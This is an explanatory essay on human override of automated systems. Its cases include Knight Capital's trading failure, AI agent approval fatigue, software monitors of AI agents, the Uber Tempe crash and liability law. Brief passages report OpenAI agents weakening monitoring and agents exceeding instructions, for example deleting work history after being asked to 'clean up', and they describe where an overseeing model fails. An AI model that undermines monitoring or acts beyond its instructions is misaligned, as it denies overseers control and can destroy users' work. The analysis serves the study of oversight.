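The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back.

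#### What could have stopped it

Nobody could have overridden these trades one by one. Someone could have disconnected the software, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do so. People are tempted to repair a system while it runs because disconnecting it also interrupts the orders it is handling correctly. A rule written beforehand would have spared the staff that decision while Knight was losing millions of dollars every minute.

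An automatic limit would have worked faster than any rule for staff. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had not connected this limit to anything that could block orders. A limit that low might have interrupted legitimate trading on ordinary days, so Knight would have had to choose the figure more carefully before connecting it.

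The easiest remedy was human review during the installation, when a second technician would have had days to check the work. The SEC noted that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server.

Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

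The penalty for the 2012 failure was $12 million, less than 3% of the loss. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls.

### What trading rules require

The SEC already had a rule on such controls when Knight failed. Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers with direct market access to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders of an abnormal price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control over the financial limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

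Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 stating only that the company had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. The more serious problem was that, in its reviews, Knight had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

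The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders and leave the others.

Cancelling orders does not reverse trades that have already gone through, and it does not prevent an algorithm from sending new orders. The regulation therefore also requires:

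- limits, set before an algorithm starts, on the value and number of its orders and on the markets it can reach
- an automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions, which lasts until a designated employee turns the system back on
- real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by independent risk staff, with alerts within five seconds
- a yearly test of the arrangements for shutting down and recovering

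At its average pace, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades in five seconds. Alerts are useful for warning people that something has gone wrong, but automatic limits have to contain the damage until those people can act.

The rules also make it easier to stop trading than to override a limit. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, says a single decision should be enough to withdraw all orders at once. A firm may override its own controls to submit a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorize it. The reverse was true of Poland's profiling software, where counsellors had to justify interfering with it but not letting it continue.

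### AI agents and approval fatigue

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, to fulfil one request. Many agents ask the user for permission before they take an action that might do harm. These requests give the user less control than they appear to, because people get tired of approving them.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents wear down the people who oversee them. Users are trying to finish their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. To judge a step properly, they have to remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could follow. The agent produces this information faster than most people can read it. When nearly every approval request is routine, users stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval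 fatigue.

Approval fatigue could also affect the agents. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may favor agents that present their plans that way, which would make the next review even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues raise this feedback loop as a possibility in a paper that reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment.

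One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions, often in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but the evidence so far suggests that people adapt anyway, largely by asking to see fewer requests.

#### How people use the controls

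*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to disagree when the question seems worth their time.

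Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the testers had no more at stake at the beginning than at the end.

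Many users have turned off approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them entirely. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience, according to Blockchain News. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes this as not much more often, which is fair for a difference of about four percentage points.

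These users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the system and interrupting it when they see a reason to. That may be an improvement if they interrupt at the right moments, but the figures do not measure whether they do.

#### Asking less often

Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need it. A company can specify what an agent may do without asking and require explicit approval before consequential steps. It can also let the agent finish a logical unit of work and have someone review all the changes together.

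Suppose an agent requests 200 approvals a day. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take a manager 100 minutes, in fragments too short for serious thought. Reviewing five finished batches for ten minutes each takes half as long and lets the manager see how the actions fit together. But batch review suits only work that the company can still undo. An agent may edit a draft contract 40 times before anyone looks, but someone should approve it before the agent sends it to the customer.

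### Keeping the controls outside the agent

Large AI companies say that people must be able to stop their models. In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* to guide its model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can complete it only by working around the rules.

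According to The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorized person must always be able to stop it mid-task.

The comparison with an insider is useful because companies don't rely on an employee's good character alone. They also limit how much money the employee can move and can revoke the employee's access. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases of its agents weakening the company's monitoring. A company that relies on training to keep a model within bounds should therefore have a second barrier that the model cannot change.

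*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that developers write down a "behavioral envelope", the set of actions that an application's agents may take, along with checkpoints where the work pauses for human permission. Separate software would enforce the envelope by checking the agents' interactions with tools, data and each other, so the limits would hold even if an agent tried to exceed them. The weakness is that someone has to foresee which actions need a limit, and companies use agents partly for work whose steps they cannot foresee.

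### Why a stop is not neutral

Stopping a system harms people who are relying on its work, even when stopping feels like the cautious choice. Suppose an agency's software is paying $500 in benefits to each of 10,000 people. After 6,000 payments, an employee notices that it is paying 2% of people twice.

Stopping the run would prevent about 80 more double payments, or $40,000. It would also leave 4,000 people without money that many of them need for rent and food. The agency can probably recover most of the overpayments later, so letting the run finish does less harm if stopping it means a delay of several days. Stopping would be the better choice if the software were sending 2% of the payments to a criminal's account, because the agency might never recover that money and the rightful recipients would get nothing.

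The length of the stop also matters. A one-hour pause may harm nobody if the bank's daily deadline is still three hours away. During that hour, staff could look for the duplicates, hold only those, and release the rest. This requires software that can stop part of its work, just as a trading firm must be able to cancel some orders and leave others.

A sudden halt can do damage, so European trading rules require a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind. An agency that pays benefits would similarly need a way to pay urgent claims by hand, and should practice using it in its stop drills.

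#### What rollback requires

After a stop, the agency has to repair what the software has already done. Rollback, which means returning a system and its records to an earlier state, is often harder than stopping the system.

The agency first has to find out where the run ended. Suppose the bank had not yet confirmed 50 of the 6,000 payments the software had sent. Restarting from the beginning would pay thousands of people twice. Restarting at payment 6,001 would leave out any of the 50 that failed, while repeating all 50 would duplicate those that succeeded. The usual solution is to give each payment a unique reference number and have the system reject any number that has already gone through. The agency must set this up before the run, because staff cannot reconstruct reliable references from an incomplete log.

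Each type of action also needs its own remedy. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup. If a bank payment has gone through, they have to ask for the money back, and someone may already have spent it. Once the recipient has read a confidential email, staff cannot undo the disclosure. Approval before the action is most valuable in cases like this, where there is no remedy.

Knight's experience shows that going back to older software can be dangerous too. The old code had caused no trouble on the seven servers before August 1, but it became harmful once incoming orders used the old setting for a new purpose. Staff must restore a combination of software, settings and incoming data that worked together, which is difficult to do safely without rehearsal.

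### Software that oversees software

If people approve dangerous commands when they are tired, a company might let other software review commands instead. In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, a separate model examines an AI agent's riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six commands that the model missed. A company that required both to approve each command would have blocked 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, hardly enough to justify thousands of interruptions.

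Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and the ones who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, reports that the overseeing model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not clearly authorize deleting its history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

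#### Shared blind spots

An AI overseer may also fail on the same tasks as the agent it oversees. Ghanem expresses the problem with a formula from research on software reliability. Let b be the chance that an agent makes an error on a given task, and t the chance that the overseer misses an error on that task. If the two fail independently within each task, the share of tasks on which an error gets through is:

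average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the tasks that are hard for the agent also tend to be hard for the overseer. Suppose that a tenth of tasks are hard:

| Tasks | Agent makes an error | Overseer misses an error | Error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (10% of tasks) | 55% | 65% | 35.75% |
| Easy (90% of tasks) | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Average of all tasks | 10% | 20% | 4.25% |

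Errors get through on more than 4% of tasks because both systems do badly on the same tenth of tasks. Multiplying their average failure rates would give an estimate of only 2%.

Human reviewers share blind spots too, but Ghanem argues that systems built on the same models or training data are especially likely to have them. Buying the overseeing system from a different company may not prevent this, since many companies train on much the same public material. Nobody has yet measured the size of the effect across systems that build, defend and test software.

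Simpler software can help because it fails in different ways. A fixed rule can block any payment above $10,000, however convincing the agent's reasons are. As a related precaution, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the overseeing model so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. But a fixed rule catches only the faults someone wrote it to catch.

#### What the manager still has to do

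Software oversight is most promising where a machine can verify the result. In a 2025 competition that Ghanem describes, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 flaws that the organizers had planted in software. A test can confirm that a flaw exists, but not that an employer ought to dismiss someone. Ghanem leaves people to decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for it, and halt it as a last resort.

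Nobody can examine every action of a system that acts thousands of times an hour, so a manager cannot have a duty to do so. Where software does the checking, the manager's main duty is to preserve the ability to intervene by setting limits and making sure that the stop control works. The manager then needs to review only samples, alerts and the cases that the software passes on. For example, Anthropic's auto mode returns to manual approval after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Someone has to read those approval requests carefully, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

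A manager who notices an error still has a duty to override that decision, and sometimes to stop the whole system. Before a benefits run begins, the manager should know how much the software can pay out before it pauses, and how the agency will pay the remaining claimants if someone stops it.

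## Who answers when an override was not used

After a harmful decision takes effect, investigators often start with the person who could have stopped it. That person is easy to find, because their name is in the log or they were sitting at the controls. The people who chose the software, set the workload or ignored earlier warnings are harder to identify.

### The moral crumple zone

In the 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. She borrowed the term from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and the company behind it, at the operator's expense.

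One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, partly because a light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts nevertheless emphasized the operators' mistakes.

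The term is easy to overuse. An operator can be both the person nearest to an accident and one of its main causes, so anyone who applies the term has to check how much control the operator really had.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if the software failed. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a mobile device. Her lawyers later disputed this, saying she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another phone.

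The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, but never as a pedestrian, so it failed to predict her path. It did not recognize the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The alarm therefore sounded about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Nobody could have reacted to the alarm in time, but a driver watching the road would have had more time to react.

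#### What the safety board found

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gave the probable cause of the crash as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was looking at her phone. The board concluded, in a passage quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, that an attentive driver "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

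The board also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. It attributed these failings to a weak safety culture. It also named Arizona's poor oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

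Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one. A colleague in the passenger seat might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian. Uber also had cameras inside its cars, but its managers rarely checked the footage. According to Fortune, the company told the board that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers were therefore able to fix the original fault, while the driver could only compensate for it.

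#### How the prosecution ended

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum.

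Vasquez fits only part of Elish's description. She had a working brake and steering wheel and probably enough time to use them, so she had much more control than an operator misled by a faulty display. She also chose to play a show at work, though boredom makes such choices more likely. But prosecutors charged only her, although other people had removed the second driver, delayed the alarm and left the footage unwatched. The safety board's findings support giving her only part of the blame.

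### When the requirement itself does harm

Uber's safety driver was part of the company's case that it could test on public roads. Governments similarly justify using software by having officials review it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and found two shared flaws.

The evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking that human oversight policies require. The policies therefore make faulty or controversial software look acceptable without fixing it. Officials feel safe adopting a system because someone will check it, and when it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to check it.

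If Green is right, requiring oversight can be worse than requiring nothing. Suppose an agency would normally reject software that gets 10% of cases wrong, but accepts it because caseworkers will review every output. If the caseworkers catch a tenth of the errors and make no new ones, 9% of decisions will still be wrong.

#### Green's remedy

Green would move the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process.

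This reverses the usual burden of proof. Suppose the agency runs a trial with 500 cases, 50 of which the software decided wrongly. Its caseworkers correct 15 of those errors but wrongly reverse 20 of the 450 correct decisions, leaving 55 wrong decisions instead of 50. The agency could no longer cite its caseworkers as a safeguard. It would have to redesign the review and test it again, or defend the software on its own record.

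Green's claim about what people can do is too broad if it means that oversight never works. Hotline workers in Allegheny County often noticed when a child's risk score was too low, and the car-parts merchants improved decisions about new products. But his remedy does not depend on it, because the trial would show whether particular reviewers can do a particular job. A bigger problem is that performance can decline after approval, as the software changes and the reviewers tire, so the agency would have to repeat the trial.

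The remedy also suits governments better than private companies, because an employer has no electorate to approve its hiring software. The employer could still show its evidence to a union, a works council or a regulator, though none of these has the same standing as an electorate.

#### A defense of the personal duty

Those who defend a reviewer's personal duty can reply that institutions approve a system for many cases at once, while errors often come from the facts of one case. A trial in January cannot reveal that a scanner will break in June. A manager who knows the scanner is broken may be the only person able to prevent a wrongful dismissal, and it would be strange to say that she has no responsibility because the company should have bought better software.

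A personal duty can also help employees resist pressure. When a supervisor wants a recommendation followed, a nurse with a professional duty to reject it has a stronger reason to give than one who is merely allowed to. If reviewers knew that only the institution would answer for mistakes, some would stop looking for them.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't refute Green. His argument that an agency should not treat untested reviewers as a reason to trust its software is compatible with the reply's point that a reviewer who sees an error should not ignore it. Both the agency and the reviewer can be at fault, because one person's blame does not reduce another's. In a scheme like Robodebt, an officer who knowingly sends a false debt notice does wrong, and the officials who designed the scheme are still just as much to blame. But the reply does not apply to a reviewer who had 20 seconds and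 could not have noticed anything.

### The liability clause in AB 2575

Courts have to decide who pays when an override was not used. California's AB 2575, a health care bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2026, would have limited one argument companies can use to avoid paying.

A software company could argue that a doctor's failure to override a bad recommendation was a superseding cause. A person who acts negligently is usually liable for the harm that follows, but not if a later event was so unusual and so independent of the negligence that the law treats it as the real cause.

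The June 2026 text of the California Legislature's *Health care services* (2026) would have barred that defense for any defendant who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system, meaning one that produces predictions or recommendations that inform patient care. The clause covered hospitals as well as software companies. Defendants could still have disputed causation in other ways and argued that someone else shared the blame.

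California already bars a related defense. *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) explains that a company that develops, modifies or uses AI cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. With AB 2575 in force, a company could not have put all the responsibility on the software or the clinician who failed to correct it.

#### One case under both rules

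Suppose a software update makes a hospital's risk tool ignore one blood test. The hospital has turned off the warning that would have revealed the missing result. A self-employed doctor could have found the result in the patient's chart but trusts the tool's low score and sends the patient home. The patient survives a severe infection but has $2 million in medical costs and lost earnings. A jury would assign 50% of the fault to the vendor, 20% to the hospital and 30% to the doctor.

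| | Current law, if the superseding-cause defense succeeds | Current law, if it fails | AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hospital | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Doctor | $2,000,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |

The table shows each party's final share. California lets the patient collect the full amount of this kind of loss from any liable defendant, but if only the doctor is liable and has $1 million of insurance, the patient may never receive more than that.

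AB 2575 would have changed the result only where the defense would otherwise have succeeded, which is probably rare. Courts generally accept that defense only if the later event was hard to foresee, and years of research on automation bias make it easy to foresee that a doctor will sometimes follow bad advice. The bill also would not have stopped a jury from assigning the doctor 80% of the fault. It would mainly have helped by removing a threat that vendors and hospitals can use in settlement talks.

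A contract could also have undone part of the benefit. Some vendors require hospitals to indemnify them, which means repaying what the vendor loses in a lawsuit, and the June text did not forbid this. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, has singled out these clauses in its own liability proposals.

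#### A death in Alabama

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 decision of the Alabama Supreme Court (reproduced by FindLaw), shows another limit of the clause. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for a heart check in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran a standard set of tests and sent the data to HeartWise, whose software reported the heart ultrasound as "normal". A nurse practitioner told Sampson, in effect, that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition that the tests were not designed to find.

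The court cleared HeartWise of negligence because interpreting the results was the clinic's job. The family's own expert, a cardiologist, blamed the clinic for giving a 29-year-old a screening program meant for people in their fifties. The court revived the negligence claims against the doctors for a procedural reason and did not decide whether they had been careless.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer, HeartWise, escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. This is incomplete, because the court still allowed the family to pursue a fraud claim against HeartWise over how it had advertised the program.

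AB 2575's clause would probably not have helped the family's negligence claim, even if Alabama had adopted it. The clause prevents a negligent company from using a clinician's later mistake as a defense, but HeartWise won because the family had not shown that HeartWise was negligent. The family might have done better by alleging that HeartWise had designed its program badly, which the complaint did not do. A vendor whose contract leaves every judgment to the doctor can therefore avoid some claims without the defense that AB 2575 would have barred.

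#### Full responsibility, limited authority

A coalition that included associations of hospitals, health insurers and physicians opposed AB 2575. In a letter, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega) — Oppose* (2026), the coalition told senators that health professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility". It also objected that the bill would give health workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision.

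These positions do not quite contradict each other. A hospital has good reason to investigate a nurse who keeps dismissing correct warnings. But an institution that limits a person's authority should accept a matching share of the responsibility, and the letter includes the limits but does not mention the institution's responsibility.

The AMA wants to go further than AB 2575 in the other direction. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a product would answer for its errors, Bettelheim reports. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) describes the AMA's underlying principle that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

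The principle is sensible, but the proposed protection may be broader than it justifies, because the doctor is sometimes the person best placed to prevent the harm. In the ignored blood test example, the doctor used the tool as intended, and the missing result was in the chart. Complete protection would give that doctor less reason to check the chart.

### Dividing the responsibility

Before anyone can judge whether a reviewer failed, they need to know what the reviewer was for. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in their 2023 article *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine roles that people may play in an automated process:

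- correcting errors
- acting as a backup in an emergency
- making the decision seem legitimate by giving reasons for it
- protecting the dignity of the people it affects
- taking legal responsibility
- standing in for human values
- slowing the process down
- keeping a human job in existence
- helping people to use the system

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often require a human in the loop without deciding which of these roles the person should fill. The roles need different powers. A clerk who explains benefit decisions to claimants needs patience and clear information, but may have no means of checking the software. If the agency blames the clerk for a wrong decision, it is holding the clerk to the standards of a different role. An organization that employs someone only to take legal responsibility deliberately creates a moral crumple zone.

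An organization should therefore write down each person's role before anything goes wrong. In the division below, each party's responsibility depends on what it can control.

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Whether to change a single output | Letting through an error that a careful person with the same time and information would have acted on |
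| Line manager | Workload, instructions and the reaction to overrides | Making careful review impossible, or punishing it |
| Senior managers | Budget, staffing and whether the system stays in use | Relying on oversight that nobody has tested, or ignoring warnings |
| Board | The executives it appoints and the reports it demands | Having no way to learn of serious failures, or disregarding them |
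| Deployer | The process as a whole | Compensating the people it harms |
| Vendor | Design, instructions and updates | Defects, and known weaknesses it failed to disclose |

The table lists the deployer separately because an organization can owe money even when no single employee deserves blame. Courts usually make employers pay for harm that employees cause through negligence at work. A dismissed worker therefore doesn't have to work out which of six managers made the mistake.

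In the Tempe crash, Vasquez would answer for not watching the road, her managers for not checking the footage, and the executives for approving a single driver. Uber both built and deployed the driving software, so its share of the responsibility was unusually large. Most employers buy their software, so the employer and the vendor can blame each other. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Newsweek's health summit in October 2026 that hospitals and leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He said that, for now, the health system is liable in most US states.

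In a sign of change, Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance. A vendor that insures itself against harm accepts that it may be partly responsible. The insurer also has a reason to ask how well the software and its reviewers perform.

#### What directors must monitor

A board cannot review individual outputs, but company law requires it to make some effort to learn about serious problems. The leading case in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, is *Caremark* (1996). Under the test as courts later stated it, directors breach their duty if they completely fail to set up any system for reporting problems, or if they set one up but consciously fail to monitor it.

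A Delaware court applied this test to Boeing after the two 737 MAX crashes. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and treated the first crash mainly as a threat to the company's reputation. In September 2021 the court ruled that these allegations, if true, were serious enough for the case against the directors to continue. The parties settled that year for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing.

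By analogy, the directors of a delivery platform that uses software to suspend thousands of workers should receive regular reports on how many suspensions turn out to be wrong. If the reports show a serious and unlawful pattern, the directors must respond. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a company's officers owe a similar duty within their own areas, so a head of human resources cannot leave all the oversight to the board.

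After one trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English court disqualified several of its former directors from running companies. The judge in *Re Barings plc (No 5)* held that directors may delegate tasks but keep a duty to supervise how others carry them out. The case involved a human trader, but directors who delegate decisions to software have at least as much reason to supervise it.

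Directors' oversight duties offer weak protection to people harmed by automated decisions. A Delaware claim requires proof of bad faith, so a board that tried to monitor the system but did it badly will usually escape liability. Directors also owe these duties to the company, which normally receives any damages. A worker who lost a job because of a faulty score gets no compensation from such a case, though it may lead the board to pay more attention in future.

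### Does blame require real authority?

The division above follows the principle that a person may be blamed for not overriding a system only if they had real authority to override it. For example, England's teachers knew that some of the 2020 grades were wrong but could not change them, so nobody can fairly blame them for the results.

The principle needs a qualification for people who lose their authority through their own fault, as a drunk driver does. Vasquez had no real authority by the time the alarm sounded, but she would have had it if she had been watching the road.

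Fear of the consequences is harder to assess, because it reduces a person's authority without removing it. A supervisor's irritation is a poor excuse for knowingly letting a family lose its home. The threat of dismissal is a much better excuse, especially if the error would cost someone a small, easily recovered sum. The strength of the excuse therefore depends on how much the reviewer stood to lose compared with the person affected. Whoever made the threat deserves blame whether or not the reviewer is excused.

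Someone who lacks the authority to change an output is excused for not overriding it, but can still be at fault for keeping quiet if they were able to report it. The Robodebt compliance officer who wrote to the head of the department could not stop the scheme, but did what a person in that position could do. People who receive such a warning can no longer claim they did not know about the problem.

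A person is to blame for not overriding an automated decision only if there was a sign of error that a careful person in the same position would have noticed and acted on. Real authority to override is not enough. For example, a radiologist with plenty of time and a working correction tool may still miss a subtle tumor that most competent colleagues would also have missed.

With these changes, the principle holds up. A person deserves blame for failing to override a system if they had real authority, or lost it through their own fault, and had good enough reason to intervene. If managers chose to withhold time, information or tools, they are responsible instead, so the principle leaves no responsibility gap in those cases.

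Applying this principle fairly depends on the evidence available. A reviewer accused of missing an error may have had 400 cases to clear that morning, but the employer holds the records that would prove it. An employer that wants to blame the reviewer should therefore have to produce the workload figures, the instructions the reviewer was given, and the record of what happened to the last person who overrode the system.
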